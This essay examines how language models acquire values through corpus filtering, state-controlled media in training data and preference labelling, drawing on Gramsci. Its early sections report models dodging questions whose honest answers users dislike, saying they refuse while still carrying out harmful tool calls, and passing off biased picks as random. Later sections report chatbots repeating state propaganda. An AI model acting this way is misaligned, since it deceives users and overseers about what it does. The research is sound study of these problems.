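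In one experiment, Wang and colleagues had twenty models choose one of two questions and answer it. All twenty tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. The penalty was 310 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, which means a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one about one time in seven. Developers commonly ask their assistants to be honest, so this suggests a gap between what models say and what they do. The evidence is incomplete because the experiment measured only what they did, and a model could avoid an awkward question and still answer it truthfully when it had to.

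In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured both the priorities implied by models' decisions and the priorities the models stated, in four kinds of medical diagnosis. Each model estimated the probability *p* that a patient was ill and separately decided whether to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. Diagnosing the illness has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) times the loss from a false alarm, and ruling it out has an expected loss of *p* times the loss from a missed case. If a model considers a missed case four times as bad as a false alarm, it should prefer diagnosing the illness to ruling it out whenever *p* is above 0.2. Yamin and colleagues inferred the losses that best explained each model's decisions, and also asked the models what losses they used.

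The models' reported costs matched between 24% and 60% of their decisions, and the inferred costs matched between 61% and 82%. All the models tended to exaggerate how much worse they considered a missed case. The inferred costs had an advantage because the researchers chose them to fit the decisions, and for Llama the reported and inferred costs matched almost the same share (60.4% and 61.3%). For GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, the reported costs matched at most 28% of decisions and the inferred costs matched 82%, a gap too large for the fitting alone to explain.

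*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared how closely models and people act on the values they report. Ten models and 47 Americans filled in a standard questionnaire about ten values, such as security, tradition and benevolence. They then chose between courses of action in situations from Reddit posts about work, money, study, relationships and ethics. The models worked through 3,000 situations and each person about 110. The correlation between the values they reported and the values they acted on averaged 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. Each correlation compares only ten values, so the difference between the two averages means little. Both are low, so on this measure people also show a gap between what they say and what they do.

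### Two outlooks or inconsistent prompting

A sceptic can reply that an assistant has no second outlook and that researchers get different answers because they ask different questions. The best evidence for this comes from *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026), in which 24 models ranked sixteen values, first in the abstract and then through choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When the models had to choose one of two options every time, the match between the two rankings varied widely. Letting the models answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions removed the weak preferences, and the correlation for one large Llama model rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the models could give these answers in the dilemmas too, many rarely chose either option, and correlations fell to around zero or below.

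The size of the gap thus depends heavily on which answers a researcher allows. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which choices also changed with the order of the options or the persona the model was told to adopt. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) notes that audits of demographic bias have contradicted each other even for the same models, with several finding a bias in favour of women and ethnic minorities. A researcher who has used only one format has little reason to conclude that a model has two outlooks.

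Still, inconsistent prompting can't explain all the evidence. Random inconsistency would push decisions in both directions, but Hofmann and colleagues used several prompts and found higher conviction rates for African American English in every model they could test. Huang and colleagues averaged their results over five wordings. Rewording changed the models' questionnaire answers about themselves by 9.3%, but their decisions by only about 2.5%.

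Some contradictions also occur within a single response, so a difference between two prompts can't be the cause. *Lumen-bench* (2026) examined 16,822 cases in which a model used software tools after a harmful request. In 8.57% of them, according to an automated judge, the model refused or objected in words while taking the harmful action. The rate was about 50% for Llama 4 Scout, while three newer models, including GPT-5.4, made no such tool calls. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes a milder case, in which models asked to pick an activity at random favoured some options but presented the choice as random.

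Researchers disagree about whether training and reasoning close the gap. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found that alignment generally made models' choices more consistent, whether or not the prompt named the values at stake, which goes against the view that training only covers up an older norm. But *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) found that models' stated values still diverged from the dialogue they wrote after explicit reasoning, using 4,941 scenarios.

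Even a stable contradiction about one norm isn't enough to show two outlooks, because an outlook has to be consistent across subjects. If an assistant's outlook put independence first, that norm should also appear when a son asks about a job abroad, or in the ending of a story about ageing parents. Huang and colleagues found that models prioritised values differently in questions about relationships and ethics than in questions about work, money and study. The assistant that puts the daughter's independence first might therefore give different advice if she asked about the cost of a carer. A mix of norms that varies by subject is closer to what Gramsci meant by common sense than to a second, coherent view of the world.

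## Pretraining text: which voices are kept and how frequency becomes a default

Near the end of his essay on common sense, Gramsci proposed studying, country by country, the organisations that keep "the ideological world in movement", and comparing the number of people who do cultural work for a living with the size of the population. He put schools and the church first because they employed the most people, then newspapers, magazines and books. He added that doctors, lawyers and army officers also do some cultural work.

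A similar count is possible for a corpus, because anyone with a copy can measure how much text each institution supplied. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) did this for C4, a corpus of about 156 billion tokens that Google researchers built from an April 2019 web crawl. Its largest source was Google's patent site. Zuckerman reports that Wikipedia came second, the New York Times fourth and his own blog 42,458th. US military websites, the counterpart of Gramsci's army officers, supplied about 34 million tokens.

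Gramsci's survey counted people, because a teacher or priest influences the people he meets. A corpus count measures text, whether or not anyone has read it, so it includes the full text of patents that hardly anyone opens but omits sermons that nobody posts online. Token counts therefore measure what a model is trained to predict, which may differ a good deal from what influences a society.

### From writers to crawled pages

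Some voices are lost before any software filters the text, because some people write far more online than others. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) examined a public copy of GPT-2's training corpus, which OpenAI had assembled from pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. Just 1% of the sites supplied 75% of the documents, with the BBC and the Guardian at the top, so much of the text was written by journalists. Young men did much of the selecting, since 71% of Reddit users in 2016 were men and 59% were under thirty.

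Where the text was written is harder to measure. Dodge and colleagues estimated that servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of C4's pages. India had only 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03%, though both have tens of millions of English speakers. A newspaper in Lagos may rent a server in Virginia, so these figures probably understate what Nigerians wrote.

Web crawlers collect hardly any everyday speech. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran sixteen filters on African American English from several sources. Most of the filters scored transcripts of natural conversation higher than tweets and song lyrics, but such transcripts are rare on the web. The researchers concluded that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters.

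In the next step, language identification, C4's builders kept a page only if software rated it at least 99% likely to be in English. For other languages, the main problem is how little text crawlers find. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that C4's multilingual version has 2.7 trillion tokens of English and 600,000 of Javanese, which tens of millions of people speak. *GlotCC* (2024) presents a web corpus of more than 1,000 languages, but its makers lacked tools to filter out adult content and personal information in some of them.

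### Blocklists and quality scores

C4's builders also deleted every page containing a word on a list of "bad" words, including "sex". The list was originally compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues found that the filter removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Only about 31% of the removed documents belonged to largely sexual clusters. Others dealt with medicine, law or politics.

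The 42% is less reliable than it looks because it depends on a dialect classifier trained on tweets. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers to check C4 texts that the same classifier had labelled African American English, and the speakers found features of the dialect in fewer than half. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The speakers' judgements also showed that the blocklist had removed many texts that stereotyped African Americans, which is what its users would have wanted.

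Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested the same kind of list and three other filters on sentences from a 2024 crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, the list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Two linguistics students who reviewed 500 sentences would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. The researchers chose many sentences on which the filters disagreed, so the error rate on ordinary web text may be lower.

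A quality filter scores a page by how closely it resembles text the developer already considers good, rather than by looking for forbidden words. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's filter from OpenAI's description, using books, Wikipedia and the Reddit-linked pages as good examples and random web pages as bad ones. They applied it to 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Gramsci had put schools first in his survey, and these articles let the researchers compare schools in rich and poor areas.

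Articles from larger schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas scored higher, but each effect was modest. A doubling of local house prices went with a rise of one percentage point, and all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject and style mattered more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points above pieces about food, and using "I" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points. If the same holds outside school newspapers, a columnist's article on the care crisis would probably be more likely to be kept than a daughter's account of nursing her father.

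The filter also scored news outlets that fact-checkers considered unreliable as highly as reliable ones. Gururangan and colleagues describe the filter as carrying a language ideology, sociolinguists' term for unspoken beliefs about language that justify how a society uses it. Like "human values", "quality" sounds like a standard anyone would accept. But the engineers who built the filter wanted to remove junk, and most of what it removed probably was junk.

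Later filters have similar effects. Deas and colleagues tested sixteen on web text, and thirteen were more likely to remove African American English than White Mainstream English. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a model of good writing, so resemblance to an encyclopaedia can't fully explain the pattern. Filters also differ widely in how much they remove. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found that one word list removed 1% to 4.2% of mentions of named people and places, while methods based on resemblance to other documents removed 11.2% to 44.6%. Quality filters still left most of the toxic text in place.

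### Deduplication and weighting in recent corpora

The companies behind the leading assistants seldom publish their corpora, so the best recent evidence comes from open models, especially the Olmo series from the Allen Institute for AI. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that the developers of OLMo 2 took its web text only from the top 10% of a deduplicated crawl, as ranked by a quality classifier. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists how many web documents remained after each step of preparing the next model's data.

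| Step | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Crawled pages | 252.6 billion |
| After filters for spam, length, repetition and non-English text | 38.8 billion |
| After removing exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removing near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removing repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

Gramsci advised any movement that wants to replace common sense never to tire of repeating its arguments, but deduplication limits the effect of verbatim repetition in pretraining text. A press agency story that five hundred websites copy will count roughly once after deduplication. The software only catches copied wording, so a slogan that people put into their own words keeps its full weight.

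Olmo 3's developers then deliberately reintroduced some repetition. They sorted the pages into 24 topics, ranked the pages within each topic by a quality score and repeated the highest-scoring ones. In an example they give, the bottom 40% of pages are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times. They trained the scorer on a few collections of text chosen as good examples, including answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations and two collections of chatbot dialogues. Zuckerman worried about models' output entering later corpora. Through this scorer, earlier chatbots' output also influences which human writing a new model sees, and how often.

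The developers chose each topic's share by training many small models on different mixtures and testing them, mostly on mathematics, programming and factual knowledge. From the results they predicted the best mixture, which contained far more science and software than the web does. The share of writing about family life rose or fell according to whether it helped small models pass these tests, without anyone needing a view on what daughters owe their parents.

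### TildeOpen's political filter

Developers sometimes filter for openly political reasons. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for 34 European languages built by Tilde, a Latvian company. Its developers argue that Russian state-controlled media pollute the web, and through it language models, with falsehoods. They first removed websites on blacklists of propaganda outlets, drawing on bans by bodies such as Latvia's media regulator. They still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda, so they used software to sort the remaining Russian text into 200 topics by vocabulary and deleted the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. The deleted topics made up about 5% of the Russian documents.

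This second step filters out text by subject, whatever the writer's position. It could remove a Russian exile's essay against the invasion of Ukraine, or a gay man's memoir in Russian, along with the propaganda. The model may then know less about how Russian speakers disagree on these subjects. Bergmanis and colleagues evaluated the base model on five benchmarks of grammar, reading comprehension and knowledge, which wouldn't reveal this loss.

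The regulator's blacklist also connects force and consent, in Gramsci's terms, because a legal ban on a website helps determine what a model later treats as ordinary Russian. But Tilde's developers stated their aim and criteria, so critics can dispute them. The effects of C4's blocklist and GPT-3's quality filter became known only when outsiders investigated.

### How pretraining turns shares into probabilities

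To see what pretraining does with the text that remains, suppose that text contains many replies to people who ask whether to move home and care for their parents. Of these replies, 70% put the asker's own life first, 25% suggest sharing the care, and 5% put duty to the parents first. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that one word early in each reply determines its framing, and that nothing in the question helps predict that word.

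If the model gives the three framings probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, its average penalty on that word is

−(0.70 log *p*₁ + 0.25 log *p*₂ + 0.05 log *p*₃).

The average penalty is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the shares. With natural logarithms, a model that matches the shares by predicting 70, 25 and 5% has an average penalty of 0.75. A model that exaggerates the majority and predicts 90, 9 and 1% has a penalty of 0.91, and one that treats all three framings as equally likely has a penalty of 1.10. Training therefore moves the model towards the proportions in the corpus, regardless of what produced them.

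Suppose a filter keeps 80% of the replies with the first two framings but only 40% of those that put duty first, perhaps because their authors write in a more personal style. Of every 100 original replies, 56 with the first framing, 20 with the second and 2 with the third survive, so the third framing's share falls from 5% to about 2.6%. The majority's share rises by less than two points, so someone who checked only the most common answer would hardly notice the filter's effect.

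The software that generates text can widen the gap further. Its temperature setting, *T*, controls how strongly it favors likely tokens. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T*, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. At a temperature of 0.5, it squares the probabilities before rescaling them.

| | Own life first | Share the care | Duty first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original corpus | 70% | 25% | 5% |
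| Filtered corpus | 71.8% | 25.6% | 2.6% |
| Original corpus, temperature 0.5 | 88% | 11% | 0.5% |
| Filtered corpus, temperature 0.5 | 89% | 11% | 0.1% |
| Original corpus, always the likeliest | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Someone who read twenty replies on a forum would see, on average, one that put duty first. A user who asks a model once gets one reply and can't see how often other views appeared. People who hold the usual view seldom mention that it is one of several, so the model learns to leave this out too. In this way, a view that was merely common in the corpus can become a norm that isn't identified as one.

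### Limits of the frequency account

A model learns how often each framing occurs in a given context, as well as overall. If the woman mentions that she lives in Lahore, or that her brothers have already refused to help, duty may become the most likely framing. The overall majority framing becomes the default mainly when the user gives no such details. An auditor who asks only the question without them will miss much of what the model has learned.

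A model can also reproduce rare text exactly. The corpus may contain only one continuation of a distinctive passage's opening words, and a model that has memorised that continuation can give it a probability near 1. Dodge and colleagues found that about 5% of the items in two tests of factual knowledge appeared word for word in C4, so a model trained on it could answer them by recalling the sentence. Repeating favoured pages seven times makes such recall more likely.

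Frequency alone doesn't show that a group leads, either. Patents are common in C4, but that isn't evidence of patent lawyers' hegemony. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require applications in a language other than English, and software translated many of these, so in some cases nobody chose the English wording.

### Changing the politics of the text

A causal claim needs an experiment in which researchers change the text and keep the rest of the training the same. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They further pretrained existing models on left-leaning or right-leaning news and social media posts, measured the models' political positions, and then used the models to detect hate speech and misinformation. Models with different leanings could apply different standards,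 depending on which group the hate speech targeted or which outlet had published the story. The researchers stress that slight imbalances of opinion in inoffensive text can cause this, so a filter for toxic language wouldn't prevent it. Their models were much smaller than today's assistants.

Dodge and colleagues found that a model pretrained on C4 favoured Jewish people over Arab people in questions such as which of two women was a bad driver. In C4, words near "Jewish" were also more often positive than words near "Arab", by 7.5 percentage points. The gap was 4.5 points in C4's New York Times articles, and there was none in its Al Jazeera articles. The researchers measured these last two results in the articles alone, though Zuckerman describes them as coming from models trained on those outlets. They also wrote that they had not shown a causal link.

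*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger comparison, also without changing the text. It covers Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, whose corpora do not overlap. Other language models sorted samples of each corpus into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral documents. About 95% of the pretraining documents were neutral, and left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 2.55 times as common as right-leaning ones. The researchers then gave the three models 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, each in 72 versions, and repeated each version 30 times. Across eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, the positions in the training data and in the models' answers had an average correlation of 0.88.

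That is a high figure, but it rests on only eight issues, and for Pythia the correlation was not statistically significant. The corpora also take similar positions, with an average correlation of 0.96. A model's answers might therefore match another model's corpus almost as well as its own, and something common to all three models could explain the pattern. A better test would pretrain two identical models on corpora that differed only in their proportions of left-leaning and right-leaning text.

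The comparison helps reconcile Bender and colleagues, who found hostile views overrepresented in web text, with Zuckerman, who finds a liberal outlook in finished assistants. Olmo 3 already leaned left on most of the eight issues after pretraining, and later training strengthened that tendency. On questions of policy, the liberal outlook seems to begin in the corpus, even if the corpus also contains a great deal of misogyny and racism. Of the three models, the researchers could follow every stage only for Olmo 3, so other models may have acquired their outlook differently.

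## State-controlled media traced from newspapers to chatbot answers

The best evidence that an institution's words reach assistants through training comes from newspaper articles written by a government. In China, the Communist Party's Publicity Department and other central bodies send newspapers finished articles with orders to print them. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched a training corpus for the wording of such articles and looked for the articles' influence in the answers of ChatGPT and Claude.

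OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training corpora, so no single test could trace an article from a newspaper to a chatbot's answer. The researchers instead ran six studies, some on open corpora and models and the others on commercial models. They concede that each result has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six together.

They started with two collections of articles, which they together call state-coordinated media. The first contains 530,694 articles that some of the same researchers had earlier identified as probably scripted, after searching about ten million Chinese newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022. The second contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought and shows users approved news.

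### From the newspaper to the corpus

In the first study, Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus with about 189 million web-crawled Chinese documents. They scored each document from 0 to 1 by how much its five-word sequences overlapped with those of a state-coordinated article, and counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. Two assistants checked a sample of pairs just above that threshold. One judged that 86% involved copying, and the other 95%.

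About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, roughly 41 times the number of pages CulturaX has from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.3% to 24%, depending on the term. Among documents on football and the weather, it was close to the overall rate.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website. Most were pages that mixed some official wording with other material, rather than reprints. Waight and colleagues think the main cause is that standard official phrases spread across the Chinese internet, often without a specific directive. So much of the wording survived in CulturaX, even though its builders had removed duplicates, because sharing a borrowed paragraph doesn't make two pages duplicates. A blacklist of propaganda outlets, such as the one Tilde used for its European model, would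 also miss most of these pages.

The second study tested whether commercial models had learned from such text. The researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each, and checked whether the models produced the rest almost exactly. The models did so for between 3% and nearly 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. Lucky guessing is an unlikely explanation, even though official language is formulaic, because the official openings had more possible continuations in CulturaX than the ordinary ones.

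### Scripted, unscripted and general Chinese text

A model can memorise a slogan without becoming any friendlier to the government that wrote it. The third study therefore changed the training text and measured what happened to the answers. Waight and colleagues used Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese, and so probably almost no Chinese state media. They continued its pretraining separately on three kinds of Chinese text:

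- scripted newspaper articles;
- unscripted articles from the same set of 46 Chinese newspapers, which the state also controls;
- general web pages from CulturaX, without those that overlapped with state-coordinated media.

Every version then received the same training in answering questions, mostly in English. GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system with those of a Llama that had received only this training, and judged which were more favourable. If a version had learned nothing relevant, its answers should have been judged more favourable about half the time. After only 6,400 scripted examples, they were judged more favourable almost 80% of the time.

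The full run used 64,000 examples of each kind. The answers to "Is China an autocracy?" show how far the versions had diverged.

| Additional text | Answer, translated from Chinese |
|---|---|
| None | China is autocratic, and its central government holds the power. |
| General web pages | China is an autocratic state led by the Communist Party. |
| Unscripted news | China is not autocratic, and its political system is a hybrid. |
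| Scripted news | China is not autocratic but a democratic country, with a "people's democracy". |

The most informative part of the experiment compares scripted with unscripted news. Scripted articles deal heavily with party meetings and leaders, which the whole Chinese press covers respectfully, and they became more common under Xi Jinping. A model trained on them might therefore turn favourable because of their topics or dates rather than the script itself. To control for this, the researchers paired scripted articles with unscripted ones of similar topic and length from the same year, and dropped about an eighth of the scripted articles because they had no match. The scripted text still had the larger effect, so broad differences in topic, date and length can't explain it.

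However, the topics were broad, such as local politics, so two paired articles could still cover different events. Both sets also came from state-controlled newspapers. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of a script within a controlled press. It does not show how much a model would change if it were trained on text from a free Chinese press instead, because hardly any comparable text of that kind exists.

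General web pages also made the answers more favourable, though less so than scripted news. This is the main support for a rival explanation, that people who write in Chinese think better of China than people who write in English do. Waight and colleagues accept that such a difference may exist. Praise for the government online may be sincere, but censors have already removed much of the criticism from the Chinese web, so the difference is hard to separate from the state's influence.

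We can infer little about commercial models from the size of the effect, because Llama was trained on the new articles last, and late training data tends to influence models most. The researchers also found a weaker effect when they translated the question-answering examples into Chinese, so later training can offset some of what a model learns in pretraining. They got similar results from a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B.

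### The same question in Chinese and in English

The extra training changed Llama's answers most in Chinese and less in languages that share few characters with it. If commercial models have learned from the same kind of text, their answers about China should also be more favourable in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, Waight and colleagues put 70 questions about China to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They translated each answer into the other language, so that nine research assistants who knew Chinese politics could compare the two in one language without knowing which was the original. These judges chose the answer that reflected better on its subject.

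They chose the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3% of the time. For 191 questions that were not about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. With GPT-4o and Claude Opus as judges and a larger set of questions, the answers to Chinese-language prompts about China won 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. For Claude, the figures were 68.8% for the smaller Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Opus, so greater size evidently didn't prevent the effect. Several models also gave more favorable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but not about Britain or the United States.

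The fifth study used questions from real users, since researchers' questions can be artificial. It took 822 prompts about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Every model again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. Political questions made up only about 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in WildChat. In a small sample of these, nearly half of the users wanted ChatGPT to write something, often for school or work, and about 30% wanted information or an opinion. Some of ChatGPT's wording therefore probably ends up in essays and office documents under the user's name.

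### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study tested whether the pattern holds outside China. It covered 37 countries, including Turkmenistan, Vietnam, Poland and Sweden, that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. One government can therefore influence most of what appears in that language. The researchers asked four models almost 5,000 questions about these countries, their institutions and their leaders, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index.

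The less free a country's press, the more answers in its national language favoured its government compared with answers in English. In the freest countries, answers in the two languages differed little, or those in the national language were slightly more critical. The link with press freedom mostly disappeared when the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages, which suggests that it doesn't arise simply because models are more polite, or less competent, in Turkmen than in Swedish. The original pattern changed little when Spanish replaced English as the comparison language.

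These models date from 2023 and 2024. Waight and colleagues repeated the main tests on current models and published the results on a companion website that shares the paper's title. Across 38 countries, governments tended to have a larger advantage in their own language where the press was less free (a correlation of −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation). Current models also complete phrases from Chinese state media far more often than the older ones did. After two years of safety work by the developers, all those tested still give more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese.

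A correlation of −0.89 is very high, but it doesn't establish causation. Countries with an unfree press also differ from others in wealth and in how much text their citizens publish online. The case for a causal link rests on the Llama experiment, which shows that state text can have this effect, and on the memorised phrases, which suggest that commercial models were trained on such text. Nobody has a commercial model trained without such text. Waight and colleagues name this as a main limitation, along with their incomplete measure of state control, which captures scripts but almost none of the indirect pressure on what people write.

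### State media in 136 countries

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, measured how much state media is in FineWeb, a widely used family of open corpora. They collected 118 million articles in 114 languages from the websites of state outlets. They divided the outlets into controlled ones, such as Russia's RT, and editorially independent ones, such as the BBC.

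Controlled outlets supplied 39% of English-language state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The share rose around 2016 because controlled outlets' pages more than doubled. It rose again from late 2024 because many independent broadcasters blocked the crawlers. When a public broadcaster keeps its journalism out of training data, more of the state-media text that remains comes from government-controlled outlets, which make theirs freely available.

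State media of all kinds made up only 0.2% to 0.6% of the English pages. The 93% also depends on the 2025 labels, which Li and colleagues applied to every year. Under those labels, American government broadcasters such as Voice of America count as controlled. With the 2022 labels, the rise is from 33% to 82%.

The shares are much larger in languages with little text online. State outlets supplied 17.8% of all pages in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian, and more than half of the Uyghur state-media pages came from controlled outlets. State outlets also supplied 7.7% of pages in Norwegian Nynorsk and 6.8% in Māori, but all of those came from independent broadcasters, so a large share of state media does not necessarily mean control.

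For Chinese, Li and colleagues found only 0.2%, about an eighth of the share that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX. The two studies used different corpora and different methods. Li and colleagues counted pages on state outlets' own sites, while Waight and colleagues looked for official wording wherever it appeared and found most of it outside those sites. An auditor who checks only web addresses will underestimate a state's contribution.

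### Live search and false stories

An assistant can also pick up state media without training on it, by searching the web while it answers. Li and colleagues simulated this by giving four models state-media articles and asking which country each of 251 disputed territories belonged to. The articles moved the models' answers towards the claims of the country that had published the articles. The effect was strongest for articles in English, which governments write mainly for foreigners. When a model received articles from all the claimants, its answers were more consistent across languages but matched Wikipedia less often.

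Several organisations have tested whether this happens in real chatbots. *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (Axios, March 2025) reported on a test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news. The ten chatbots tested repeated arguments from Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites, a third of the time. The network published over 3.6 million articles in a year, apparently aimed more at chatbots than at human readers.

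A later test was more encouraging. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Half of the questions assumed the story was true. One asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and all six chatbots rejected the premise. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They left falsehoods unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, although the AI summaries above those results did worse.

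*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), seems to contradict this. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% and 71% of their answers. But GDI deliberately asked about data voids, subjects that mainstream outlets had barely covered. When it asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, almost the only pages about it came from Russian state media. NPR instead used stories that NewsGuard had already fact-checked, so a chatbot could find a rebuttal if it searched.

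The two tests also define failure differently. GDI counted an answer as repeating a claim even if it named the Russian Defence Ministry as the source and warned that nobody had confirmed it, as Claude did for Volnoye. Of the answers that repeated a claim, 28% of Claude's and 48% of Mistral's presented it as true, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers. Those rates are still worrying, but they are much closer to NPR's.

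NPR asked its questions only in English. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports a NewsGuard test of eleven chatbots on ten false pro-China claims in both English and Mandarin. The chatbots repeated the claims 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin, although three of them did worse in English. Stock phrases of Chinese propaganda appeared in 7% of the English answers and 18% of the Mandarin ones. An answer from Inflection's Pi is a clear example of what Gramsci described, a ruling group's position presented as common knowledge. It called the claim that Taiwan belongs to China "the broad consensus of the international community and common sense."

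These tests are weak evidence about training, because the chatbots could search the web and many of the stories were only weeks or months old. If Claude's training had ended by July 2026, a claim about a village that month must have reached it through search. Search usually provides links that users can check, and a company can block a site within a day. In a small GDI test, blocking 191 sites removed them from nearly all of Claude's search results, but Claude endorsed the claims about as often as before. Material learned in training comes without links, and a company can't delete it by blocking a site.

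The tests also check for false statements of fact, while Waight and colleagues measured how favourably a model describes a government. A chatbot can correctly report who shelled a monastery and still, when asked in Chinese, describe China's political system much as the Publicity Department would. Good results on these tests are therefore no evidence against state media's influence on how favourably a chatbot describes a government.

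### Coercion in China and consent abroad

This case meets the six conditions for hegemony better than any of the corpus studies that only count whose text is in the training data. The Communist Party is an organised group that leads a society. Its wording passes through newspapers, websites, crawlers and AI companies, mostly without any intent to help the Party. The source of the wording is also lost along the way, so someone in Vancouver who asks an assistant about China in Chinese gets an official phrase presented as the assistant's own words.

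None of the six studies shows that users consent, which is a condition of hegemony. None asked users what they believed before or after reading an answer. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which exposure to state media influenced foreigners' views of a government's legitimacy, but those experiments don't establish what effect a chatbot's answer has. A student who has ChatGPT write an essay on party policy doesn't necessarily agree with it, since he may only want the mark. The studies also give no sign that the party has conceded anything to win these users over. The party probably gains if they think well of it, but no one has measured that.

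Within China, the party's control of the text rests partly on coercion. Editors must print the scripts, and censors remove replies. The scripts add favourable text to a model's training data and censorship removes critical text, much as a quality filter can thin out replies that put duty to one's parents first. The model then learns this mix as the way people write about China. Gramsci's formula of hegemony protected by the armour of coercion fits this better than consent alone, and for the newspapers "domination" is probably the more accurate word. Governments can also impose rules directly on AI developers, but the party can influence OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through training data without such power over either company.

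Institutions other than states could also have this influence. In a smaller study of vaccination schedules, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health bodies affect models' answers. They expect the influence to be strongest when an institution produces a lot of text, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that has little other text and few speakers elsewhere. The advice to the daughter who won't move home fits these conditions poorly. "Setting boundaries" is a fixed phrase that is common in English, but therapists, columnists and strangers on forums all use it without instructions from any ministry. Matching text against a known source worked well for the Publicity Department, but here it would have no obvious source to start from.

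## Preference labels: how judgements of better and worse become a standard

People can settle on a phrase such as "setting boundaries" without orders from anyone, because they correct one another. Gramsci, who had studied linguistics, explained how in a note from his last prison notebook, which appears in the *Gramsci Reader*. He wrote that everyone follows a "spontaneous" grammar without knowing it. People also produce a "normative" grammar, even where nobody has written it down, by monitoring, teaching and censoring each other. They do this with questions such as "What do you mean?" and with mimicry and teasing. A peasant who moves to the city ends up speaking like the people there, and those who stay behind try to imitate urban speech.

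Writing a grammar for a whole country means choosing one form of the language as the standard, so Gramsci called it a political act, though not necessarily a bad one. Only about 2.5% of Italians spoke standard Italian at unification in 1861, according to an estimate in Ives's *The Grammar of Hegemony*. The novelist Alessandro Manzoni wanted to send Tuscan schoolteachers around Italy to spread the Tuscan form. Gramsci thought the result would be artificial. But he also attacked the school reform of 1923, which dropped grammar lessons, because upper-class children would still learn the educated language at home and poorer children would not learn it at all.

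This idea fits preference training better than common sense does, because people absorb common sense without comparing alternatives. A labeller who marks one of two answers as better is correcting the model, usually without stating a rule. The developer's guidelines for labellers correspond to the grammar book. Some are close to literal grammar rules. Kirk and colleagues quote one team's instructions for judging summaries, which include "Present tense should be preferred". Another team told its labellers that "answers which make you read less are better".

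In a village, people who are teased can tease back, whereas a labeller corrects a model that cannot object. She often follows instructions from whoever pays her, and most of the assistant's future users take no part. Models may also have some influence on people, since *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) notes that users' preferences may drift towards habits that models already have.

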